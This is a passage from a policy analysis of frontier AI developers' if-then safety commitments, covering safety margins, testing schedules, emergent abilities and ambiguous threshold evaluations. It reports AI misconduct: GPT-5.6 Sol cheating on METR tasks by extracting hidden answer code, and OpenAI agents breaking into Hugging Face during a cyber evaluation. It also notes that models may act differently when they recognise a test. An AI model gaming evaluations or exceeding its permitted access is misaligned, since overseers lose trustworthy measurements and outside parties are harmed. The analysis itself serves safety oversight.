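OpenAI's framework also relies on forecasts in other places. The company starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and requires extra protection for models "forecasted to reach" Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI took precautions with its Astra model because preliminary tests could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks. Acting on that uncertainty creates a margin of unknown size. None of the three companies calculates its margin from a stated rate of progress, test interval and lead time.

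### The cost of a wide margin

A developer unsure of the rate could choose the widest margin, but it would have to maintain protection that it might not need for years. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's expanded monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A company that takes on such overhead 21 months early gives less careful rivals an advantage. It is also close to building the safeguard now, which the sceptic in the earlier example refused to do.

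Wide margins also produce more false alarms. If progress stalls at 100-hour tasks, a trigger at 3.6 hours will have forced the developer to build safeguards against a danger that never arrived. After a few such alarms, a company will want to loosen its trigger, and the frameworks allow this. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could decide that a test had been "overly conservative" because it left more than the sixfold buffer, then design new tests, update the policy and continue training. Google may likewise adjust an alert threshold if a model reaches it while still far from the critical level.

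This is sensible when a trigger is badly placed. But the company makes the decision just when it has the most to lose by stopping, and its judgement that the danger is still distant is partly a forecast. A very wide margin might therefore protect people less than a narrower one that the company is willing to honour.

Developers can reduce the burden of early triggers by setting a separate one for each safeguard. In the example with a four-month doubling time and no pause, a safeguard that takes a year to build needs a trigger at 10 hours, but one that takes two months can have its trigger at 57 hours. If securing the model weights takes a year, the developer can start that early and leave quicker work, such as filters for dangerous requests, until later. Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint and OpenAI's High level for self-improvement both follow roughly this order, with better security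 coming first. This may reduce the burden only modestly, however, because the slow work can also need many staff. Anthropic expected its stronger security standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees.

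## How much can a model change between one test and the next?

Testing more often lets a developer keep a narrower safety margin, but only if capability grows smoothly enough for a test to detect the growth before it exceeds that margin. Developers have tied their tests to computing power, the calendar and new model releases, and each choice involves predicting where progress will come from.

### When the next test falls due

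Anthropic's 2023 rules required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and another every three months. The compute rule covered progress from larger or more efficient training runs. The three-month rule covered improvements to a finished model, such as better instructions or extra training on particular tasks, which add almost nothing to training compute.

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the limit between tests from three months to six, because its teams had been testing so often that they had too little time to make the tests thorough or improve their methods. It counted later improvements to a model in calendar time because it had no more precise way to measure their effect. The six-month limit is therefore a forecast of how fast models improve, since it is safe only if half a year of such improvements cannot carry a model across the margin. In the same revision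 Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin, saying the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the right size.

When progress speeds up, the compute rule brings the next test forward but the calendar rule does not. In Anthropic's illustration of an ordinary year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months and the six-month limit comes first. If the pace doubles, the fourfold increase takes less than four months and triggers the test first. With only a six-month rule, effective compute would then grow ninefold between tests, compared with threefold at the ordinary pace.

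Since February 2026, Anthropic has timed its risk assessments mainly by schedule. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers its models pose and the protections around them. It has kept this interval even though it declared in November that it had met its threshold for dangerously fast automated research.

Anthropic allows exceptions. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misbehaviour or automated research, than any it has publicly analysed. Because the 30 days start with that decision, they don't limit how long staff can use the model beforehand. These deadlines apply to publishing, and the company can test more often. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on reviewing models before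 internal use.

Google and OpenAI test mostly around releases. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first offering it to outsiders, except in low-risk cases such as sharing it with a small group of trusted testers. When it trains the model further, it checks whether the new version has become capable enough to need another assessment. These checks use general benchmarks and sometimes short versions of the tests for dangerous capabilities.

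OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, a tighter interval than Anthropic's. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests agentic systems, which act on their own over many steps, if they substantially extend what AI can do, even when only its staff will use them. Minor updates need testing if they bring unexpectedly large gains, but detecting those gains already requires a test. OpenAI has built automated evaluations that it can repeat often. It explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. A testing schedule based on training compute could miss such improvements.

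Forecasts also affect when OpenAI tests a model still in development. It assesses an early version if its forecasts and threat analysis suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

Other companies combine these methods. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Microsoft repeats its preliminary tests at least every six months, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold.

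| What sets the date | Example | Suits progress that comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Anthropic's fourfold rule | Larger or more efficient training runs | Gains made after training |
| The calendar | Microsoft's six-month rule | Any source, at a steady pace | Sudden acceleration |
| Release | Google's assessment before external deployment | New models that go to the public quickly | Long internal use before release |

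The European Union's Code of Practice lets developers schedule lighter tests by time, computing power or stage of development. It also asks them to estimate when their models will pass risk levels that none has yet reached. One developer's framework, in a copy published by METR (2025), includes such date forecasts in the commitment itself.

### Models at work before release

Tests timed to releases come too late for dangers that begin inside the company. A model can sabotage its developer's work, or speed up AI research, as soon as staff begin using it, and thieves can steal its weights even before that.

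Serious problems can arise before a model is released, as OpenAI found in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A test scheduled just before release could not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing.

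Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or experiment in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, is stricter. It requires a safety review before a model moves from isolated research into everyday use by staff, and another before it is released to the public.

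SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google DeepMind would also require a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before large-scale internal use of models that had reached certain critical levels. This still depends on someone testing the model early enough to know that it has reached such a level. Californian law requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

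Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies assess the risks of a new frontier model before they begin training it. Moving the check earlier makes it safer in one respect, but the assessment would have to rest on a forecast of what the training will produce, because there would be no model to test yet.

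### The emergence debate

Even frequent tests give little warning if an ability appears all at once. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected apparent examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, which meant that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved abruptly. If the ability to help make a weapon appeared this way, one fourfold increase in compute might take a model from harmless to dangerous.

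In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. Steady improvement can look like a jump when an answer earns a mark only if every part is right. Suppose an answer has ten symbols. A model that gets each symbol right 80 per cent of the time will produce a perfect answer about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power of ten). At 90 per cent per symbol it will succeed 35 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, 60 per cent.

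When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, GPT-3's progress looked smooth. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring methods. One gave credit only for an exact match and the other only for choosing the right option.

A developer who tracks the underlying skill may therefore see a jump coming. But a steady gain in skill could still produce a sudden rise in risk. Someone making a weapon needs many steps to go right, and a nearly finished weapon may harm nobody, so the all-or-nothing score may be the better measure of danger. If ten steps must all succeed, raising the reliability of each from 80 to 95 per cent makes overall success more than five times as likely. Real projects are messier than this, because people can retry a failed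 step, and a model cannot supply scarce materials or steady hands.

Later research suggests that scoring explains only part of the pattern. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models did no better than chance on some tasks until their training loss, a measure of their prediction errors, fell below a certain value. They saw this even when they scored the tasks on a continuous scale.

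Also in 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned existing models on a task, or trained them further on it, the ability to do it appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would have. From this shift they could sometimes predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That range matches Anthropic's old testing interval, but the researchers used standard benchmarks, not tests of dangerous skills. In a more discouraging 2025 review, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple scaling trend in only 39 per cent of the cases they examined.

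### Improvements after training

People keep improving models after the main training run. They connect a model to a search engine or a calculator, write better instructions, have it make several attempts and pick the best, or fine-tune it on selected examples. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues tried to put these improvements on a common scale. For each technique, they estimated how much extra training compute would have raised the model's benchmark score by the same amount, and called this the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of five means the improved model performs like one trained with five times the compute.

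Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain of more than five, and some had a gain of more than 20. They were also cheap, as fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training run. A wide range of people could therefore apply them to a model after its developer had tested it.

A technique with a fivefold gain would exceed the fourfold interval between tests in Anthropic's early rules, and one with a 20-fold gain would exceed the sixfold margin as well. At the ordinary pace in Anthropic's illustration, a fivefold gain equals nearly nine months of progress and a 20-fold gain equals more than 16 months. But Davidson and colleagues took their figures from benchmarks that suited each technique, and two techniques used together may bring less than the product of their separate gains.

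Newer estimates also suggest that the gains can be large and depend heavily on who makes the improvements. In 2024 METR compared an early version of GPT-4 with a later one that OpenAI had trained further. The later version scored 26 percentage points higher on METR's tasks, about as large a gain as that from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's own attempts to improve the model's performance added another eight points, which could have been due to chance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that training models to reason at length before answering improved results on some benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would.

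The software around a model can matter as much as further training. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. It used two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model.

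A developer can account for known techniques by using them in its own tests. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to test models without the safety training that might hide an ability, and to consider the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. It also left a margin for improvements in the following months, but acknowledged that their size was very difficult to estimate. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may eventually get a model to do.

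Anthropic also pointed out in 2024 that there is no clear line between working very hard to draw out a dangerous ability and training the model to have it. A developer that tests too gently will miss abilities that others find later, while one that pushes hard enough may create the ability it was looking for. A reassuring test result is therefore partly a forecast that nobody will soon find a much better way to use the model.

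### The assumption of continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks. The paper assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. Other developers mostly leave this assumption unstated.

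Shah and colleagues argue for this partly from the history of AI, where broad measures of performance have tended to rise smoothly as developers put in more resources. Other technologies offer some support too. AI Impacts, a research group, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each produced more than a century of progress at the earlier pace, all at once, on some measure. Such jumps seem to be rare, but the researchers looked for striking cases, so their list can't reliably show how often they happen.

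Much of DeepMind's approach depends on the assumption that capabilities improve without large jumps. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind plan to find problems in current models, fix them, and apply what they learn to slightly stronger ones. They accept that this method would probably fail if AI went in one step from today's chatbots to systems that could do all human work. Google's alert thresholds depend on the same assumption. They can warn of a critical level before the next assessment only if a model passes through the range below that level.

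The continuity assumption is about how capability grows with inputs such as compute and research effort, so it does not require steady progress from month to month. If AI speeds up its own development, several years' worth of research effort might fit into one, and capability could rise sharply within a few months without violating the assumption. A developer that tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute can rely on the assumption directly. One that tests twice a year, or at each release, also has to forecast how much the inputs will grow between tests.

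Particular skills can also jump while general capability improves smoothly, and most triggers measure particular skills. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that each new generation of models had emergent capabilities, which made future models unusually hard to anticipate. It hoped that dangerous capabilities would follow smooth trends, so that it could predict when they might arrive. In August 2026 it still listed sudden change with scale among the limitations of its case that misbehaving models posed little risk.

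### Steady averages and sudden leaps

General capability has followed its trend closely since 2025. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Using data up to the end of 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Extending the trend from GPT-5's score gives about 166 for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. At that rate, the best score rises by seven or eight points in a six-month test interval.

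Scores on ARC-AGI-3 moved very differently. People can solve all its puzzles, which come without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. On 3 September, less than six months after the launch, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which allows a like-for-like comparison. A developer that tested only in March and September would have seen ability rise from almost none to a great deal between one test and the next.

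This probably overstates how suddenly the underlying skill arrived. The foundation designed the test to be hard for existing models, which helps explain the very low first score. The score also depends on how many actions a system needs compared with a person, so a model that solves puzzles inefficiently earns little credit until it improves. This is similar to the effect Schaeffer and colleagues described, in which the choice of metric makes gradual progress look sudden. The highest scores in July and September also came from different companies, each of which could have tested its own unreleased models in between.

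Cyber capability is closer to what triggers a real commitment. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in late 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026 it reported, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that newer models had performed above the trends it had fitted to earlier ones. A developer that had used those trends to choose its test dates would have left too much time between tests.

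OpenAI's ratings rose quickly over the same period. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High cyber capability, as a precaution. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached Critical. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the same change between two specialised models, with GPT-5.6 Cyber rated High and GPT-6 Cyber rated Critical. These ratings show that a model can move up a whole level between one named version and the next, but the levels are too broad to show how far its ability rose.

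A trigger can behave more like Epoch's index or more like ARC-AGI-3, depending on how the developer writes it. One of Anthropic's conditions for automated AI research refers to the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, so a broad index is a fair comparison. Most triggers for weapons advice and cyberattacks refer to particular skills. A steady index is weak evidence that those skills will improve steadily, because a large jump on one benchmark barely moves an index built from many.

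### How good the forecasts have been

In 2024, David Owen, a researcher at Epoch, used the results of weaker models to predict how models trained with ten times as much compute would score. His predictions of the average score across a set of difficult language tasks were off by about 6 percentage points, while his predictions for individual tasks were typically off by 18. If a developer set a trigger at 50 per cent on a test because it believed that danger begins at 70, an error of 6 points would leave most of that 20-point margin, but an error of 18 would use up nearly all of it.

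Expert judgement has sometimes done worse. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well models would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The best score at the time was about 7 per cent, and the forecasters expected about 13 per cent by June 2022. The actual figure was 50 per cent.

More recently, experts underestimated AI progress in biology. In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts, biologists and superforecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected this after 2030. The institute then worked with the test's makers and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done it. Developers use results like this as triggers in their if-then commitments.

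Those forecasters were predicting a year or more ahead. A developer choosing a test interval needs to predict only a few months ahead, and it has private results from partly trained models. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute, but said that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

The record therefore makes forecasts a reasonable basis for setting the interval between tests when the trigger concerns general capability, but a much weaker one when it concerns a single dangerous skill. For a single skill, a developer can rely less on forecasting by running quick tests every few weeks and after every significant improvement to the model, then starting a full evaluation if the scores change. Google's checks on newly trained versions and OpenAI's automated evaluations are steps toward this. But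 quick tests mostly measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability, such as answers to exam questions, and the laboratory trials that come closest to measuring the ability itself can take months.

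## What happens when tests cannot say whether a threshold has been crossed?

A developer learns more from a quick test for a dangerous capability when the model fails than when it passes. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky ranks tests from the ideal experiment down to sets of questions, and each step down saves time and money by leaving out more of the real task. Failing a question set is good evidence that a model would be a poor adviser, provided the testers tried hard to get its best performance. A pass is much weaker evidence of danger, and Karnofsky warns that the model may have memorised similar questions.

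Suppose two people are judging whether a new model could coach a novice through making a weapon. One puts the chance at 80 per cent and the other, a sceptic, at 5 per cent. The model is given a set of questions that a dangerous model would pass 99 per cent of the time, but that a harmless one with good textbook knowledge would pass 80 per cent of the time. If the model fails, their estimates fall to 17 per cent and about 0.3 per cent. If it passes, their estimates rise only to 83 and 6 per cent. That a pass changes their estimates so little hardly matters while models fail such tests, but by 2025 they were passing many of them.

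### Claude Opus 4 and the zone of ambiguity

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without establishing that the model needed them. These protections are meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They combine more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights with classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous material.

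According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to use ASL-3 protections for its next top model before it had determined whether that model would need them. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold not to need them. But that model had improved on tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. It wanted the protections ready early so that it would have time to refine them. The decision therefore relied partly on a forecast of how fast capabilities would improve, whereas a simple if-then commitment would rely on a test result.

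The tests of Opus 4 did not settle whether it had crossed the threshold. In its safety documentation for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic separates "rule-out" evaluations, in which a poor score shows a model is below a threshold, from "rule-in" evaluations, in which a good score shows it is above. Rule-in evaluations are much harder to run because they usually require trials with people, and most of Anthropic's evaluations were rule-out.

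| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a biological weapon, with and without the model | Up to 2.8× improvement acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
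| DNA designs that work and evade screening | Both, for at least one pathogen | Never both together |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent. The improvement was within Anthropic's acceptable limit, and every participant made critical errors, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger. This was sensible with such small groups. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, and at the extremes of both margins the improvement ranges from 1.3 to 6.3 times, which includes both cut-offs.

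Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic assessed alongside Opus 4, scored between 50 and 80 per cent on both virology tasks, a range that supported neither conclusion. Anthropic therefore had to rely on its overall judgement. It left Sonnet 4 under the older protections because the model gave people less help in the planning trial and outside experts found it similar to its predecessor.

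Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger protections because it had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. When it announced the decision, Anthropic explained that its policy required the protections in that case as well as when a model had reached the threshold. It could remove them later if they turned out to be unnecessary, but it noted that judging a model takes longer as the model approaches a threshold.

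Nine months later, Anthropic was still uncertain. It wrote that capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had anticipated, and described biology as a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low, but the passes were not enough to make a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such long studies end.

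### A trial with 153 novices

Anthropic did not name the trial it had supported. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this kind. The results show that the question is hard to settle even near the top of Karnofsky's ranking.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools, and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including models from the Opus 4 series. None of the models had safety classifiers switched on. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling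 DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent).

Other results favoured the AI group. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On growing cells, 69 per cent of its members succeeded, against 55 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step. Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered people somewhat or more than doubled their chances.

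Someone who already thought these models harmless could point out that even the top of this range is below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, although that limit applied to a whole weapons project and the 1.4 applies to a single task. Those who were already worried could answer that a determined attacker might do better, since participants had only four hours of training in using AI and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The researchers caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

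The trial was also too small. Its designers had to forecast the result to decide how many people to recruit, and their forecast was too high. They assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Experts and superforecasters in a companion study predicted 12 and 27 per cent, which was closer but still too high. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, raising that chance to 80 per cent would take more than 600 people.

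The results appeared in February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. If the relevant skills had doubled every four months, as time horizons have on recent estimates, the newest models would have been nearly four times as capable as those available at the start. Applying the findings to a current model therefore requires an estimate of how fast models have improved since, which the trial might have made unnecessary.

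### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI has faced the same uncertainty in biology and cybersecurity. In July 2025 it rated ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use software on its own, as High in biology and chemistry, meaning that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI gave this rating without definitive evidence that the model could do so, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

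The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent was no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, and it did worse than the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory protocols. But it correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Outside experts thought that it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skills and judgement.

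OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and that several minor gains could together carry a model across it. This is a good reason for precaution when progress is gradual, because a developer that waits for one decisive jump may never see one. Fortune (2025) quoted a member of OpenAI's staff who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice, but thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision. OpenAI then gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

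In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in its documentation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected its models to reach High capability in cybersecurity in the near future. Three months later, it gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three "canary thresholds", which are scores on tests of finding vulnerabilities, carrying out a whole attack and working consistently. A model must pass all three to count as High, but passing does not prove that it is High, partly because the simulated networks in the tests have no defenders.

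GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had judged its predecessor too inconsistent for the High rating, yet the new model scored 90 per cent on the benchmark for consistency and its predecessor 87 per cent. Once the new model passed, OpenAI could no longer argue that it was below the threshold, but the results did not prove that it was above. Public statements can easily obscure that distinction. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it the company's first model that "hits 'high'", although OpenAI said in its announcement that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

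### Three time horizons for one model

A numerical measure can be just as inconclusive. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The first two estimates were also very uncertain, with 95 per cent ranges of 5 to 40 hours and 13 to 11,400 hours.

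According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released months earlier. The highest put it far beyond anything METR could reliably measure. In the earlier example, danger began at 160-hour tasks and the compromise trigger was set at 62 hours. That trigger would not fire at 11.3 hours but would fire at 71, and at 270 the model would be well past the danger point. None of the three ways of counting is obviously right for a safety threshold. A model that exploits a flaw in a test has not shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some skill at exploiting flaws, which is a worry in cybersecurity.

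METR considered none of the three figures robust, but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far beyond existing ones. This judgement was reasonable, but it used extrapolation in place of a measurement that had failed. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

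### Which way the default points

When the evidence is inconclusive, the developer still has to decide whether the safeguards apply. A commitment can require them only once tests show that a model is dangerous, or require them by default until tests show that it is safe. Under the first rule, Anthropic and OpenAI could have released Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra protections.

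The two people judging the new model would want different rules, although they have seen the same result and agree about how reliable the test is. After the model passed the question set, one put the chance of danger at 83 per cent and the other, the sceptic, put it at 6 per cent. The safeguard in the earlier worked example was worth having only if that chance was at least 10 per cent. The first person would therefore presume the model is dangerous, and the sceptic would presume it is safe.

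Those beliefs depend partly on timelines. Someone who expected the capability in 2026 will readily believe that a high-scoring model from that year has it, while someone who expected it in 2045 will look for another explanation, such as memorised answers or the gap between textbook knowledge and laboratory skill. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some support to the second of these explanations. The commitment was meant to let these two people use a test instead of arguing about dates. When the test is inconclusive, their disagreement about dates becomes a disagreement about what the present model can do.

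### Agreeing on the default in advance

A supporter of if-then commitments can reply that the parties should choose the default before there is a model to argue about, as Anthropic did. Criminal courts also set the default in advance. Jurors can accept that the prosecution must prove guilt without agreeing on how many defendants are guilty, because they think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Similarly, a sceptic might accept a precautionary default because leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be much worse than overprotecting a harmless one.

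This works, but it exposes the sceptic to the cost of false alarms. In the three-year worked example, the commitment was worth 4.5 to him. If a false alarm makes the developer spend 10 on an unnecessary safeguard, he should sign only if he thinks the chance of one is below 45 per cent. If the response costs 40, as a long pause might, the commitment is worth only 3 to him before false alarms, and the limit falls to 7.5 per cent. To decide whether to sign, he has to predict how likely harmless models are to pass the rule-out tests within the three years. The two sides can agree on a precautionary default fairly easily if the response costs little, but agreement is much harder if the response is a pause.

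The precautions so far have been fairly light. Anthropic described the burden of ASL-3 on its operations as reasonable. The classifiers need moderate extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests, though vetted users can get exemptions. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company sends suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex requests to a less capable model and expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. Much of the inconvenience probably falls on biologists and security researchers whose ordinary work resembles an attack.

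Precautions may also last longer than intended. To lift one, a developer needs a test that a harmless model would still fail, but models now pass many of the existing tests. Seven months after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still treating its new models as High in biology.

Anthropic has had similar trouble with its next level, which covers help for state weapons programmes. In one test, the model must come up with unusual ideas in harmless biology. The test's makers expected human experts to score about 10 per cent, and Opus 4 scored 45 per cent. Anthropic did not know what score would indicate danger, so it did not treat the test as strong evidence that the model was safe. It also expects the safeguards for higher levels may be far more costly, or even impossible for one company to provide alone. Such costs give a company a reason not to declare that a threshold has been crossed, and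 GovAI lists this incentive among Anthropic's justifications for rewriting its policy.

A precautionary default also does little to persuade people who never agreed to it. Anthropic had hoped that when its models crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to press other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made its case weak. A rival or legislator who presumes that models are safe can take the same ambiguous results as a reason to wait.

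## What if a safeguard takes longer to build than the trigger gives warning?

Waiting for better evidence is safe only if the developer can build the safeguard soon after the evidence arrives. Anthropic took less than two years to build its filters against misuse. Protecting a model from a powerful state's spies may take twice as long, and nobody knows how long it will take to ensure that a very capable AI system has no harmful aims.

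### How long safeguards take

Anthropic promised ASL-3 protection against misuse in September 2023 and activated it 20 months later, in May 2025. Anthropic writes that it developed its classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard.

Research took up only part of the time. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, has said that many departments had to cooperate. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the live product and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and decided who deserved an exemption. Companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same checks. Anthropic also had to hire heavily, according to a statement that Karnofsky quotes in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

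Twenty months is a rough guide, since Anthropic might have moved faster if it had thought the danger was closer. But capability that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time. By the margin formula, a developer that started building the safeguard only when the trigger fired, and did not pause AI development, would have to set the trigger at 1/32 of the danger level.

Protecting model weights from theft can take much longer, depending on who might try to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and defines five security levels, each based on the attackers it should withstand.

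| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept on servers, never on staff computers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
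| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A network completely cut off from the outside world |

RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Because they disagree this much about what to build, they are unlikely to agree on how long it will take.

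Developers still seem to have security work to do. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies had roughly completed SL2 and were moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She noted that none of this information is public.

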